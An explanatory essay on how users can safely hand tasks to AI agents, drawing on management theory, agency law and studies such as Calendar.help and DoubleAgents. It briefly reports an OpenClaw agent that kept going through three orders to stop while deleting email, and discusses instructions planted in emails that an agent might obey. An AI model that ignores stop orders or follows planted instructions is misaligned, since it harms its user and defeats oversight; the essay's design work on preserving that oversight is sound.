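A summary such as "Your trip is booked, your meetings are sorted and your inbox is clear" gives the user nothing to check. A useful one lets her find the choices she might disagree with while she can still change them. Suppose that she turned down the €940 hotel and chose to phone in to the client meeting. The summary could then look like this:

> **You can still change**
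>
> The hotel is 3 km from the venue and costs €468. You can cancel for free until Sunday at 6 p.m.
>
> **Decided without asking you**
>
> The budget meeting is now on Monday at 4 p.m. because no earlier time suited everyone. [See the other times]
>
> Your flight includes hand luggage only. A suitcase would have cost €38 more.
>
> **Done**
>
> I booked the non-refundable flight you confirmed for €412. The total with the hotel is €880. I moved three internal meetings and archived 188 messages without deleting any. [See all changes]
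>
> **Not done or not checked**
>
> 12 newsletters are still in your inbox.
>
> The hotel has not confirmed that you can check in after 11 p.m.

The hotel comes first because she can't change it after Sunday. Even an accurate summary would be too late on Monday, so it has to arrive before the earliest deadline for undoing anything it covers.

The second part is the hardest to write, because the agent may not have identified some of its choices. Sun and colleagues asked their reviewers for the decision, its effect and the evidence for it. The same three items would help the user. She can judge the new time for the budget meeting much faster if she sees which other times the agent considered.

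Amounts, dates and counts should come directly from the tool calls, as in a confirmation prompt, and each line should link to the record of those calls. Tang and colleagues recommend that systems show which parts of a page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it ignored. Most users won't want all of this for every booking, but someone who finds an unexpected charge will need it.

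The last part keeps the user from taking an omission to mean that a task was done. If the summary didn't mention the late check-in, the user would reasonably assume that the agent had arranged it.

People can skim summaries just as they can approve prompts without reading them closely. A developer can test for this the way Anthropic tested permission prompts, by planting a known error in the work and counting how many readers find it before the deadline to undo it.

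## The comparison with taking on a human assistant

People who hire an assistant also have to decide what to hand over and when they want to be asked. In the first weeks, a new assistant asks many questions, such as how long meetings should last and who may see the calendar. He remembers the answers and doesn't ask again. His employer then gives him discretion over one kind of task at a time, perhaps starting with internal meetings and adding client meetings later. Even after years, he checks with her about anything unusual, such as an invitation from a journalist.

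An agent could follow the same course. It would ask clarifying questions in the early weeks, use standing rules and learned preferences where a person would use memory, and escalate unusual cases. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, who thinks AI has to earn trust over time, much as people do. Building trust this way assumes that an assistant's past work is good evidence of how it will handle the next task, which is less true of an agent than of a person.

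### Five degrees of initiative

*Who's Got the Monkey?* (Oncken and Wass, 1974) explains why managers run out of time while their staff run out of work. When a subordinate says "we've got a problem" and the manager promises to think about it, the manager has to make the next move. Four subordinates who each hand over three problems a day leave the manager with 60 by Friday, and an AI agent can produce that many questions in a few minutes.

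The article lists five degrees of initiative. Applied to Thursday's client meeting, they look like this:

| Degree | What the agent does about the clash |
|---|---|
| 1. Wait until told | Nothing, until the user mentions it |
| 2. Ask what to do | "Thursday's client meeting clashes with the conference. What should I do?" |
| 3. Recommend, then take the resulting action | "You're both free on Monday at 10. Shall I move it?" |
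| 4. Act, but advise at once | Moves the meeting and tells her immediately |
| 5. Act, then routinely report | Moves the meeting and lists it in the weekly summary |

Oncken and Wass tell managers to forbid their staff the two lowest degrees of initiative, waiting until told and asking what to do, and to agree on a degree for each problem. An agent should usually recommend something rather than ask "What should I do?", because a recommendation saves the user the work of finding a free time. But a recommendation is also easier to approve without thinking. The agent should still wait to be told before doing some things, such as permanently deleting mail.

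Acting first and telling her at once suits an internal meeting, which she can easily move back, but not the client's.

### Express authority, implied authority and ratification

The law of agency deals with whether an assistant was entitled to act at all. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has expressed to him, that she wants him to take the action.

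Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of a driver who has to deliver a package across the country and may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning points out that without implied authority, describing the duties would take so much effort that agents could not be used efficiently.

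On the Lisbon trip, the user expressly authorises a flight and a hotel for under €900. This implicitly authorises the AI agent to give the airline her name and date of birth, but not to accept terms that have nothing to do with the trip. Open Casebook describes a case in which a tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to do so. An AI agent that accepts personalised advertising while booking a hotel makes a similar mistake.

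The principal's past conduct can also show what she has authorised. DeMott, in *Ratification*, notes that it matters whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and accepted them. If the user had read three trip summaries showing that the agent went €20 over budget, and never objected, a human assistant in the agent's place might reasonably conclude that small excesses were fine. An AI agent can't easily tell whether she read the summaries, so it should propose a rule and let her confirm it.

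Ratification is approval after the fact. The principal accepts something the agent had no authority to do, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. DeMott explains that the principal must know all the material facts and that the consent must refer to something specific. By that standard, "looks good" in reply to a summary of 30 items would be poor evidence that the principal had accepted any one of them.

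People also ratify actions they dislike to avoid a greater loss. If the agent books the €940 trip without asking, the user may keep it because cancelling would cost her €200. A system that recorded this as an ordinary approval would wrongly learn that she doesn't mind going over budget.

Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends, even if nobody says so, when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the organisers cancel the conference, a human assistant stops booking. A software spending limit would still allow the payment, so the AI agent has to notice the change itself.

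The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so these rules are a guide to designing an AI agent's permissions, but they don't settle who is liable for its actions.

### What people handed to Calendar.help

*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheduling service that looked like one assistant but relied on many people. Users copied "Cal" into an email, and Cal agreed a time with the other participants. The service split the work into small steps, such as finding the chosen time in a reply. Software did the steps it could, and human workers did the rest. If a request didn't fit the standard procedure, a worker with scheduling expertise took it over entirely.

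The researchers started with 11 busy people and six freelance assistants who shared an inbox. They then built the software, tested it with 24 people and released it to employees of a large technology company. In the last and largest study, 178 people made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of these (86%) led to a meeting.

Most requests were simple, since 84% were for meetings between two people. Many users were recruiters arranging calls with job candidates, which may have raised that share. Even so, 61% of requests needed the expert worker at some point, often because somebody sent an unexpected reply, no proposed time suited everyone or an invitee didn't answer. Developers of scheduling agents should therefore expect frequent exceptions, and an agent can't pass them to an expert unless its developer provides one.

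When users signed up, the service asked for a few default preferences, such as the usual length of a meeting. Other preferences emerged only as people used the service. Some wanted the invitee's phone number in the invitation so that they could make the call. At first, expert workers emailed invitees to ask for it, and later the researchers added this step to the standard procedure. A longer sign-up questionnaire might have missed this preference, because few people would think to mention it.

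Users also decided what to delegate based on whom they were meeting. They typically avoided using Cal to set up meetings with people more senior than themselves. One user, whose job was to build relationships with people at other companies, sometimes called Cal his "colleague" because he didn't want to seem to rank above them. These accounts come from interviews and emails, so they don't show how common such concerns were. But they suggest that permission to "schedule meetings" is too broad even when the assistant is good at scheduling.

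Nearly half of the 178 people made only one request, and 35 made ten or more. The study is therefore better evidence of what people try to delegate than of how a long working relationship develops.

### How DoubleAgents users gave up some control

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's willingness to delegate changes with practice. Its agent organises a university seminar by inviting speakers, sending reminders and assigning dates. The user teaches it through policies written in ordinary language, email templates and "stop hooks", which are conditions under which it must pause and ask. If a speaker asks to present by video and no policy covers this, the agent asks the user. If she agrees, it adds a policy that also applies to later speakers.

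Users can rehearse with simulated speakers, which fits weeks of correspondence into minutes. Ten daily users of generative AI did this in two sessions on consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. They remained much less comfortable with letting it draft and send them, though that rating also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. Their reported reliance on the system rose from 4.90 after the first session to 5.75 after the second.

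There was no significant change for emails in which the agent asks a speaker for clarification. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies. Like an employer with an experienced assistant, participants were more willing to hand over routine work than unusual cases.

These ratings don't show that the participants were right to delegate more. The study had no comparison group and no real speakers who could be offended, and people can become more comfortable through familiarity alone. In a separate test, Long and colleagues measured how well the agent chose the relevant policies in 30 situations. It scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and irrelevant policies. An employer would be slow to give more discretion to a human assistant who often overlooked instructions or applied the wrong ones.

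Two doctoral students then used the system for three real events and invited 27 speakers. They found it helpful, but one had to go back to the simulation because real replies were more complicated than the rehearsed ones. Both approved every action, so the trials can't show what happens when users let the agent send emails by itself.

The method still has an advantage over the rules screen in Yan's experiment, where most people chose "ask" before they had seen any requests. DoubleAgents users could write a rule while looking at a concrete case, which probably makes it easier to be specific.

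### Where the comparison fails

A human assistant who forgets an instruction usually remembers it when his employer objects. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which had lost her instruction to wait, kept going through three orders to stop in a screenshot that Willison reproduces. (Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails.)

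Better engineering could remove most of this problem by having the software enforce standing rules and by connecting a stop button to the program that runs the tool calls. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants, and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. Better memory would not stop an agent from misapplying a rule it still has, as the policy test in DoubleAgents shows.

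An agent's skills are also more uneven than a person's. An assistant who writes tactful letters to investors can probably also tell when one of them is losing interest. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant quoted by Goldman, had a client who wanted to automate such letters. The AI drafted them beautifully but couldn't tell when a funder needed a different approach. Better models may narrow these gaps, but the user can't know in advance which ones remain, so she needs separate evidence for each kind of task. Success at booking flights should count for little when the agent first writes to a client.

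Planted instructions are harder to deal with. Fraudsters deceive human assistants too, but a person knows that a stranger has no right to give him orders by email. A language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text, and has to work out which to follow. Training and automated reviewers reduce the risk but don't remove it. Months of good work on honest emails are also little evidence of how the agent will respond to a hostile one, so limits on what it can send or spend should stay in place however good its record is.

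An agent can work so fast that its user has no time to step in. A person who takes 20 seconds to file a message needs over an hour to file 200, and his employer may notice a mistake after the first ten. An agent that takes two seconds per message finishes in under seven minutes. An easy fix, which adds some delay, is for the software to pause after the first ten messages and show the user what the agent has done.

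Unlike a human assistant, an AI agent can change overnight through a model update while its name, notes and permissions stay the same. ChatGPT agent, for example, was less reliable than Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, so a user who had tested only Operator would have had outdated evidence. The software could suspend any permissions based on the old model's record until the new model has completed dry runs of a sample of past tasks. This would catch large changes but might miss rare ones.

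Engineering cannot make an AI agent answerable for its mistakes. DeMott explains that a human agent who exceeds his authority breaches a duty to his principal, even if he does so unwittingly. The principal may have a claim against him, and he may lose his job. An AI agent has no money or job to lose, so the user bears the loss unless she can recover it from the company that supplies the agent. When a mistake would be expensive, she therefore has good reason to give an AI agent less discretion than she would give an equally accurate person.

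### An illustration: the first three months

Suppose the user starts using her new agent a few weeks before the Lisbon trip. The events and figures in this example are invented. The table uses the degrees of initiative from Oncken and Wass, and the software enforces them.

| Kind of action | Day one | After two months | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive newsletters | Recommend | Act, report weekly | Act, report weekly |
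| Move internal meetings | Recommend | Act, tell her at once | The same, except meetings with contractors |
| Email colleagues about meeting times | Recommend | Act, tell her at once | Recommend |
| Pay for travel | Recommend | Recommend | Recommend |
| Move client meetings | Recommend | Recommend | Recommend |
| Delete mail for good | Wait until told | Wait until told | Wait until told |

On the first day, the agent reads her calendar and looks up what it can. It then asks who counts as a client, what she usually spends on a trip, who may know when she is away, and when it shouldn't disturb her. She sets a card limit of €900 per trip and blocks permanent deletion, but doesn't try to list all her preferences.

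During the first month, the agent books the Lisbon trip with her approval and learns that she likes aisle seats and free cancellation. It also proposes 40 changes to internal meetings. She corrects six of the first 15, mostly because they cut into lunch, and none of the last 25. Because she has read each proposal, her approvals are evidence of the agent's accuracy, but 25 good proposals in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. An error rate that high is acceptable for meetings that colleagues can easily move back, but not for payments.

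The agent then proposes a rule that it may move internal meetings without asking first if it tells her at once, and she accepts. In the second month, she checks ten of the changes at random and finds nothing wrong. After sending 30 of its drafts unchanged, she also lets it send short emails to colleagues under the same rule.

In week nine, the agent moves a meeting with a contractor who has a company email address but works on site only one day a week. She keeps the new time because a second change would annoy him. The software records that she accepted only this move, and meetings with contractors go back to "recommend". The agent can still move other internal meetings on its own, since the mistake reveals a gap in one category. If it had followed an instruction planted in an email, or continued after she told it to stop, she would have cut its access to read-only until somebody had found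 the cause.

In week eleven, the vendor replaces the model. The software resets every action the agent could take alone to "recommend" and runs the new model on saved requests without executing anything. Its choices for newsletters and internal meetings match her earlier decisions, so the agent regains those permissions the same day. But four of its 20 test emails to colleagues include the reason she is away, which she had always removed from the old model's early drafts. She goes back to approving these emails before the agent sends them.

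By then, the agent has also made six recommendations about client meetings, and she has agreed with all of them. She still wants to be asked about the seventh, because six cases are too few to justify risking a client.
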